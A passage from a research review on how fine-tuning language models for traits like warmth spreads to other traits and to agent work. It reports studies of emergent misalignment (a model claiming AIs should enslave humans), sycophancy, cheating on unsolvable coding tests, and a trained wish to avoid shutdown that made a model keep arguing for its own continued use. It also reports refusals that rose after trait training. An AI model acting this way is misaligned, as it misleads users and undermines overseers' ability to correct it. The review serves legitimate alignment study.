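The cold rewrites show that training on these conversations does not by itself make models less accurate. The system prompt result suggests that the models already linked warmth with agreement, since a prompt can only draw on what a model has learned. But the researchers counted validating language as part of warmth and included it in the warm rewrites, so some of the extra agreement may come from their definition. They suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give, but leave open whether this would keep models both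 warm and honest.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on bad examples of one narrow task can change its whole persona. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and describe it most fully in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1. Some of GPT-4o's answers included the claim that AIs should enslave humans.

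Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code also did much less harm when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. By analogy, blunt answers that seem to come from a contemptuous writer could affect a model's persona more than equally blunt answers that seem to come from a busy one.

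An instruction that the developers delete before training can also produce the effect. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued sequences of numbers, then removed the instruction and trained other models on the sequences. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained models gave misaligned answers, mainly to questions in a format similar to the training data. Models trained on numbers that GPT-4o had generated with an ordinary prompt, or with none, showed almost no misalignment.

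*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the model's internal activity. The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset caused broad misalignment. After training on the bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice in the same areas did not have this effect.

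To find what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each with its own direction. They took four steps:

1. They compared the average activity of 2.1 million features before and after training.
2. They selected 1,000 whose activity had increased.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misalignment.
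4. They studied the ten with the strongest effect, looking at the texts that activated them most.

Several of the ten features corresponded to bad characters, and the researchers called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined.

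The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad advice. Each answer received only a single score, which carries far less information than a full text, but the model still became broadly misaligned. They suggest that training drew on a persona the model already represented. Some of the models trained this way mentioned having a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

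*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a later study of four open models, traces such features to web documents about villainous characters and domination. However, it also reports that fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did. The form of the training text therefore matters as well as its subject.

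In OpenAI's experiments, just 200 good examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Betley and colleagues reported that when good and insecure code were mixed, misalignment appeared only if at least 75% of the examples were insecure. The 50 blunt answers make up only 5% of the file of 1,000 and are much milder than insecure code, so they are unlikely to produce a hostile persona.

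Training on a narrow set of negative examples does not always make a model malicious. Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions that expressed beliefs such as being worthless. These models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of similar questions, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for models trained on data known to cause emergent misalignment.

### Spillover among 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues made the most systematic study of spillover. Their 24 traits included agreeableness, sycophancy, cooperation, spitefulness and a tendency to claim sentience. For each trait they prepared 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, each with one answer high in the trait and one low. They also scored every answer on the other traits, and replaced questions whose two answers differed on several of them.

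They then tried to raise each trait in up to four ways: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, SFT on the 50 high answers, and GRPO (reinforcement learning) with a judge model's trait score as the reward. They also used SFT to lower seven of the traits. The models were Qwen3.5 9B, its base version and Nemotron 3 Super 120B.

The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B after training for A:

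S(A → B) = z_B(after training for A) − z_B(before training)

To calculate z_B, the researchers converted each judge score s, from 0 to 100, into log[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)]. They averaged the results over the test questions and divided by the standard deviation of the converted scores. The conversion stretches both ends of the scale, so a rise from 95 to 99 counts about as much as one from 50 to 80.

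Each run trained a model on one trait and measured changes in the other traits as well. Across the successful runs, the other traits changed on average by about a quarter as much as the target trait. This ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method, including GRPO. GRPO learns from low-scoring answers as well as high-scoring ones, but this did not prevent the other traits from changing.

The table shows some of the larger effects of SFT, averaged over the three models.

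| Trained trait | Changed trait | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Agreeableness | −2.2 |
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Cooperation | Agreeableness | −0.52 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

The results for cooperation show the risk of choosing a trait by its name, since a cooperative model sounds harmless. Spillover between traits could also be mostly one-way. Training for honesty and humility reduced narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism hardly changed honesty and humility.

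The matrix contains less evidence about warmth itself because the researchers excluded failed runs, and SFT failed to raise agreeableness or caring about the user in either chat model, perhaps because both models already scored highly. Among the traits that tended to change together, sycophancy was in a group with narcissism and power-seeking, while agreeableness and caring about the user were in another. This seems to conflict with the link between warmth and sycophancy in Ibrahim and colleagues' models. The results may differ because Hunter and colleagues screened their answers for unintended traits, whereas the warm rewrites deliberately included validation. If so, careful screening could weaken the link.

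Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once and used one judge for all the scores. A second judge mostly agreed with the first on a sample of 1,200 answers, but people made only spot checks.

### Training on nothing in particular

Some spillover has little to do with the trained trait. To measure this, Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each model on similar datasets meant to bring out no particular trait. They also calculated each trait's drift, which is its average change when models were trained for the other traits. The table gives both figures for three traits in Qwen3.5 9B.

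| Trait | Drift | Change after neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |

Neutral training typically changed a trait about half as much as ordinary spillover did. For all three models together, the correlation between drift and the neutral changes was 0.46.

Drift alone predicted SFT spillover with a correlation of 0.58, which suggests that about a third (0.58²) of the variation in the ranking of spillover effects did not depend on the target trait. In Qwen3.5 9B, drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between the chat model and its base version. Further training of almost any kind may therefore undo some of the character that post-training gave a model. For example, training a chat model for an unrelated trait could make it care less about users.

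Training on neutral text can also make a model describe itself more favourably. When Wu and colleagues trained three models on emotionally neutral replies, the models chose answers expressing the belief "I am worthy" 14 to 24 percentage points more often. This is another reason to include a neutral control.

### Personality changes from subject matter

A developer may not intend to train personality. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on eleven mixtures of ordinary text, such as legal documents, medical papers and programming forums. Each mixture contained about 69 million tokens. They then gave every version a Big Five questionnaire with about 1,000 items, scored from 1 to 5.

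| Trait | Original model | Range across the eleven versions |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.77–3.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.93–3.46 |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.91–3.16 |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 2.86–3.14 |
| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75–3.15 |

The largest change was 0.42 points, while answers to individual items typically varied by more than one point around their average. Extraversion fell in all eleven versions, whatever the subject, which looks more like drift than the effect of a particular kind of text. Every score is also close to 3, the middle of the scale, and questionnaires have proved unreliable for base models.

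Wang, Zhuang and Liu attribute the differences to features of the language in the training text. They suggest, for example, that the academic "we" in mathematical writing made one version more agreeable. They describe such links as causal, but they compared only eleven versions of one model on several features, so some links could have arisen by chance. Varying one feature at a time would be a better test. Their results still support checking a model's character after training unrelated to it, with a questionnaire or preferably a test of behaviour.

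### How well anyone can predict spillover

If developers could predict spillover, they could choose labels that avoid the worst effects. Hunter and colleagues tested several forecasts by measuring how well each correlated with the actual spillover from SFT.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same SFT on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
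| Drift | 0.58 |
| Neutral training | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best versions | 0.34–0.35 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the results without seeing any of them, though it could read the test questions and scoring rules. The researchers asked it to reason from eight theories, including persona selection, or from none. Its forecasts had correlations of 0.21 to 0.35 with the results, and no theory clearly improved on using none. Forecasts based on human psychology did best on pairs of traits that are strongly linked in people, with a correlation of 0.41, but they predicted that cooperation would make models kinder and less punitive, and the opposite happened.

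Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is broadly right about the direction of these changes but far from complete. In particular, it does not explain why SFT and GRPO had different side effects when they targeted the same trait. The correlation between their side effects was only 0.42.

A developer can still use the better forecasts as an early warning of some side effects. Asking the original model to be warm in a system prompt and then testing its other traits takes very little work. Training a smaller model on the same file would probably give a better warning, although the match between models in this study was also imperfect.

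### Whether opposite training has opposite effects

If training a trait up and training it down were mirror images, the effects of cold answers would reveal those of warm ones with the signs reversed. Drift makes this unlikely. Suppose that any training lowers a model's concern for users by 0.5, and that training for confidence raises it by a further 0.2 while training for doubt lowers it by 0.2:

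confidence: −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3

doubt: −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7

Both kinds of training make the model less caring. The effect of the trait is 0.2, half the difference between the two results, and the drift common to both is −0.5, half their sum. A developer who ran only one kind of training could not separate the trait's effect from the drift.

Training on warm rewrites consistently made Ibrahim and colleagues' models less accurate, but training on cold rewrites left two of the three models about as accurate as before. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, but both versions moved away from the original model's political beliefs, usually in similar ways.

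In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in a model's internal activity. They trained a base model separately on 24 traits and measured how its activity shifted on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed partly in the same direction, even for traits with opposite effects on behaviour. A component common to all the traits made up about half the length of each shift. After the researchers removed it, the shifts for supposedly opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

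These models all learned their target trait from supervised fine-tuning on positive examples. Training against a rejected answer as well might cancel some of the common component, if that answer shares the chosen answer's incidental features.

### Training the Big Five traits separately

*Persona Cartography* (2026) trained small add-on modules to raise or lower each Big Five trait separately in six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Increasing a module's strength generally moved its trait further in the intended direction. The effects of several modules roughly added up, and moderate strengths preserved the models' general abilities.

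Each module changed its own trait most but also affected other traits and the model's safety behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests. Raising it reduced harmful compliance but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Combining the modules for higher agreeableness and higher conscientiousness gave a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones than either module alone.

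The researchers adapted the open pipeline of Maiya and colleagues so that the teacher model wrote the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones. They found that this reduced unintended changes in other traits and helped the modules that raise and lower a trait work in opposite directions. Reversing the module that raised neuroticism had much the same effect as using the one that lowered it. Modules with nearly opposite effects therefore seem possible when the same model writes the positive and negative examples, though the researchers treated this setup as a choice of method and did not make it their main experiment.

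Even this pipeline had side effects. The researchers trained a control module with instructions not to vary any of the five traits. When they wrongly told the model that its answers were mistaken, the control module changed how often the model apologised by almost as much as the module for higher agreeableness did.

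## Whether a trained trait carries over to new tasks

Training can make a model warmer in chat without making it warmer in the rest of its work. Suppose that the 950 warm answers are all chat replies to people who were nervous about something. After training, the model could meet three kinds of situation that the file doesn't cover:

- A new topic in chat, such as a user who can't make sense of a tax form.
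- A new format, such as agent work, in which the model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. It might have to move a meeting and write to everyone invited.
- Pressure towards another persona, such as a user who tells the model to play a contemptuous boss.

Good results on new chat topics are weak evidence that a trait will carry over to agentic tasks or hold up when users push against it. Tests of user pressure also need a more careful standard, because the trait should give way to some requests but not others. For example, a user who asks for blunt feedback should usually get it.

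### From chat to agent work

In May 2026, a follow-up test compared chat with agent work, using the models that Maiya and colleagues had released. It covered ten of their eleven personas in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. In chat, each model answered 300 ordinary messages. In the agent setting, each model received a long system prompt with a list of tools, then a task from a user. It called tools and received simulated results until it sent an email. The test then applied Maiya and colleagues' classifier to the chat answer or the body of the email to identify the persona.

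For the fully trained models, the classifier's F1 score in chat was 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. On the emails, it fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. The drop varied a lot between personas.

Each stage of character training still helped. On the emails, the original models scored at about chance level (0.09), and the models trained only with DPO scored 0.18 to 0.26. Adding introspection training, which uses the models' own reflections and conversations, raised the range to 0.29–0.55.

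Some of the drop could come from the measurement. The classifier was trained on chat answers, and a short email gives it less text to judge from. Sarcasm is also inappropriate in an email written on a user's behalf, so a model may have good reason to hold its persona back there. To test these explanations, the researchers removed the agent instructions and asked the models to draft the same emails. Most of the gap came from the agent set-up and a smaller part from the email itself. But the researchers didn't test the classifier on emails of the same length deliberately written in character, so the score a fully preserved persona would get is unknown.

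The test also didn't measure what the agents did. A warm agent might check that a new meeting time suits everyone before sending the invitation, and a classifier that reads only the email would miss this.

A study of personas set by a prompt suggests, by analogy, why a trained trait may not carry over well to agent work. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), a model with tools booked a trip while playing travellers whose personas matched survey data. It mostly took the cheapest option. Travellers with low incomes never chose comfort, while those with middle incomes did so 7% of the time and those with high incomes 32%. The personas shifted the model's choices in the expected direction, but usually not enough to override its default of taking the cheapest option. A model that has learned to finish tasks efficiently may have a similar default that outweighs a trained trait such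 as warmth.

The other cause is ordinary software that fails to resend the persona's description. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that an agent lost its persona because a program sent the description only on the first turn. On the second turn, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, although the model could still see the whole conversation. A developer who relies on a "warm" tag in the system prompt should check that the software sends it on every turn.

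The obvious response for the warmth file is to add warm examples from agent work, such as emails, progress reports and messages about failed steps. Reviewers would also need a description of warmth that fits these formats, because if "warm" means "opens with sympathy", they will label hardly any good business emails as warm.

### Rewarding traits in realistic situations

OpenAI has reported much broader transfer from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm, and corrigibility (staying open to human correction). OpenAI calls the traits a starting point for research, not an answer to which values AI should have. The traits do not include warmth, so the results apply directly to a label such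 as "honest" but only by analogy to "warm".

A language model wrote each training conversation from descriptions of one trait and one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. The conversations were meant to be hard, with competing values or uncertain facts. In one, a user is writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a study that the assistant had cited earlier. Each conversation had its own scoring criteria. For the turmeric conversation, a good answer had to retract the claim, invent no new citations and offer only claims that the user could check.

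The trait label therefore influenced training from outside the training text, by shaping the prompt that generated the conversation and the criteria that scored the answers. These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

| Domains in the trait data | Tests | Tests with a better score | Average change |
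|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and health | 44 | +9.1 points |
| All twelve | The 16 of these that use data from real users | 14 | +3.6 points |
| Health only | 19 tests unrelated to health | 17 | +11.3 points |

With all twelve domains, scores improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 of the 53 tests and got significantly worse on three. The average gain was smaller on data from real users, so the headline figure may somewhat overstate the gain in everyday use.

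The health-only model provides the best evidence of transfer to new topics. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on trait data that left out health and science, and it still improved on tests about health and mental health.

Some of the gains also carried over to new formats. The model became less deceptive when using tools, though none of the trait data rewarded good conduct with tools. This looks very different from the email result, and the two experiments differ in almost everything, including model size and training method. The kind of trait may also matter. Honesty is part of an agent's task, since the agent has to decide whether to report a failed step, but it can finish its work well without sounding poetic. Warmth probably falls in between.

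As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but scored its answers for general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model scored on the traits improved on seven. The transfer therefore came from what the criteria rewarded. A developer who collects many emotional conversations but rewards any helpful answer should not expect a warmer model.

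The trait training also made the model refuse more often. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, because the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests with every refusal left out. But on tests of whether a model encourages unhealthy emotional reliance, the trait model got a perfect score while its refusals rose by 33 points. A model meant to be warm could pass such a test by turning lonely people away, so its developer should read the answers as well as the score.

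### Pressure towards another persona

Jagadeesh and colleagues then put a persona prompt before each conversation in five tests of health and mental health. Two of the prompts asked for a harmful persona, and one asked for a careful medical persona. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

| Persona prompt | Ordinary training | Trait training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
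| Gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives harmful answers about mental health | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The trait model lost much less than the other model under the harmful prompts but gained about as much from the helpful one, so the smaller loss did not come from ignoring persona prompts altogether. A developer would want similar behaviour from a warm assistant, which should agree to be brisk but not to humiliate someone.

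Further training can also put pressure on a trained trait. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.36 in a model without reinforcement learning and by 0.08 in the trait model. However, the first model also lacked the ordinary reinforcement learning that the trait model had received. A large amount of reinforcement learning on any data might make a model's behaviour harder to change, so this comparison doesn't show that the traits caused the smaller drop.

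### A replication with open models

OpenAI has not released its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* and tested the idea on open models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B with GRPO for 100 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 prompts at each step. They reproduced the main results. The model improved on the traits in domains left out of training, did better on other alignment tests, and became more resistant to harmful persona prompts.

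Samyani and Jozdien found much weaker effects in the other models they tried, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve these models, and that newer models may have had less room to improve. Both clear successes so far are in OpenAI's models, but this may be a coincidence, since there are only two weaker cases.

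The way GRPO works shows how the two explanations could be connected. GRPO judges each answer against the others that the model wrote to the same prompt:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all 16 of a model's answers already meet the criteria, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Harder situations or stricter criteria would produce different scores. If eight answers then scored 0.6 and eight scored 1.0, the average would be 0.8, the standard deviation 0.2, and the advantages −1 for the lower-scoring answers and +1 for the higher-scoring ones.

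A "warm" or "not warm" mark could easily fail in this way, since chat models already tend to be warm when someone is upset. Criteria such as "responds to the user's particular worry" and "corrects the mistake without scolding" would distinguish between more answers. A developer can check this with little effort before training by having the model answer each prompt several times, then drop or rewrite any prompt whose answers all get the same score.

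### Training on the reason for a behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on answers with open ethical reasoning carried over to new situations better than training on good conduct alone. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (July 2026) tested this with a much simpler habit, putting the final answer in a box. They ran SFT on Qwen3-4B using only maths questions, then asked it for things like gift advice and technical instructions.

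| Maths answers used in training | Boxed answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Boxed answer only | 10.3% |
| Neutral sentence, then boxed answer | 62.5% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box, then boxed answer | 94.5% |
| The same, with the boxed answer left out of the loss | 97.4% |

Trained on examples alone, the model learned to box the answers to maths questions. Adding the sentence made it box nearly everything, even when the loss did not include the box. De la Fuente and Conmy think the model first writes the sentence and then acts consistently with it. The habit also carried over well when the sentence appeared at different places in the answer.

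This sentence states a rule without giving a reason for the habit, so it resembles a trait label written in the first person. A user has to supply the prefix "warm:", but the model learns to write this sentence itself, so the reminder also appears on new topics.

The result for the neutral sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", is harder to explain because the sentence has nothing to do with boxes. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates from 21.5% upwards, and de la Fuente and Conmy offer no explanation. Perhaps the model learned to associate the box with whatever sentence came with it, then wrote that sentence in answer to other questions too. If so, part of the benefit of a stated reason may come from repetition rather than its meaning.

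Experiments on two richer traits give better evidence about the effect of including reasons in training data. In one, De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice that showed concern for animals. One version of the answers explained this concern, while the other made the same practical recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons for them. On 200 new prompts, the model trained on the first version showed more concern for animals than the model trained on the second. It also left animals out of answers about programming, where they were irrelevant.

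The researchers chose the second trait, a wish to avoid being shut down, as an example of behaviour that developers would not want. Training used single answers, while the test used conversations of up to eight turns with an auditor model. The answers with the most explicit reasons again had the strongest effect, so reasons can spread a bad trait as well as a good one. When acting as a university help desk assistant, the trained model kept arguing for its continued use after the user had repeatedly asked for just a short incident note.

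Explanations written by GPT-4.1 produced stronger traits than explanations written by the model being trained, but they also reduced that model's accuracy on difficult science questions more. In a separate experiment using the methods of Li and colleagues, mixing the model's own answers to unrelated questions into the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the trained behaviour. Adding those answers only afterwards also restored accuracy but weakened the behaviour.

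These results suggest that answers in the warmth file should include reasoning that connects the trait to the situation. Before replying to the panicking user, the model might reason that fear makes a long list hard to use, so it should reassure first and suggest one step. The wording should vary, or the model may learn a stock sentence. Such reasoning could also help in agent work, where the model often has to write a plan before it acts, though de la Fuente and Conmy did not test agents with tools.

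### Predicting transfer from value representations

Developers would like to know before training where a label's effects will spread. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to predict this for values taken from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four base models on each of 49 values separately, once with SFT and once with DPO. They then measured how each trained model acted on 66 values in 11,188 situations where two values called for different actions.

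If a is the share of situations in which the model followed a value before training, and a′ is the share afterwards, their measure of transfer is:

transfer = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half of the remaining gap and scores 0.5. A fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5.

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of representing a value as a list of numbers, and tested how well the similarity between two values predicted transfer from one to the other. Representations of the values' written descriptions were nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.05 between similarity and transfer. The best methods used the model's internal activity on answers that supported or opposed a value, and reached 0.45. No measure of similarity could have scored above 0.89, because transfer between two values is not always equal in both directions.

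A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it is far enough above 0.05 to matter when choosing labels. The definitions of "warm", "supportive" and "encouraging" are almost no help in predicting how training on one will affect the others, even though the words look nearly interchangeable in a list of traits. A developer can learn more by writing example answers for each label and comparing those. The comparison may not require the final model, since the pattern of similarities between values was much the same across the models tested, with an average correlation of 0.84.

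The same representations helped predict whether a model would keep its values under pressure. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values. They inserted a reply that went against those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models returned more often when their representations of the six values were more similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between written descriptions of the values did not predict this reliably. A developer who trains "warm" together with other traits may therefore get a persona that better resists pressure if the example answers for those traits produce similar activity in the model. Choosing traits this way could conflict with the need for a model to be both warm and honest, if it represents comforting people and correcting them very differently.

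These predictions concern transfer between values, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether a value carries over from chat to agent work. Similarity can also mislead. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how details in a persona prompt, such as risk tolerance, changed a model's choices. The researchers learned how training had altered these effects under one set of prompts, then tried to predict the effects under another. The patterns for different prompts looked almost identical, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the researchers removed the average that all the details shared.

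After the prompts were reworded, a newly learned pattern predicted the model's choices better than the old one in all six pairs of models tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often reduced the old pattern's accuracy less. This work used prompted personas and choices between two options, so it applies to trained traits only by analogy. It supports using similarity to decide which labels and situations to test first, then testing them with several wordings.
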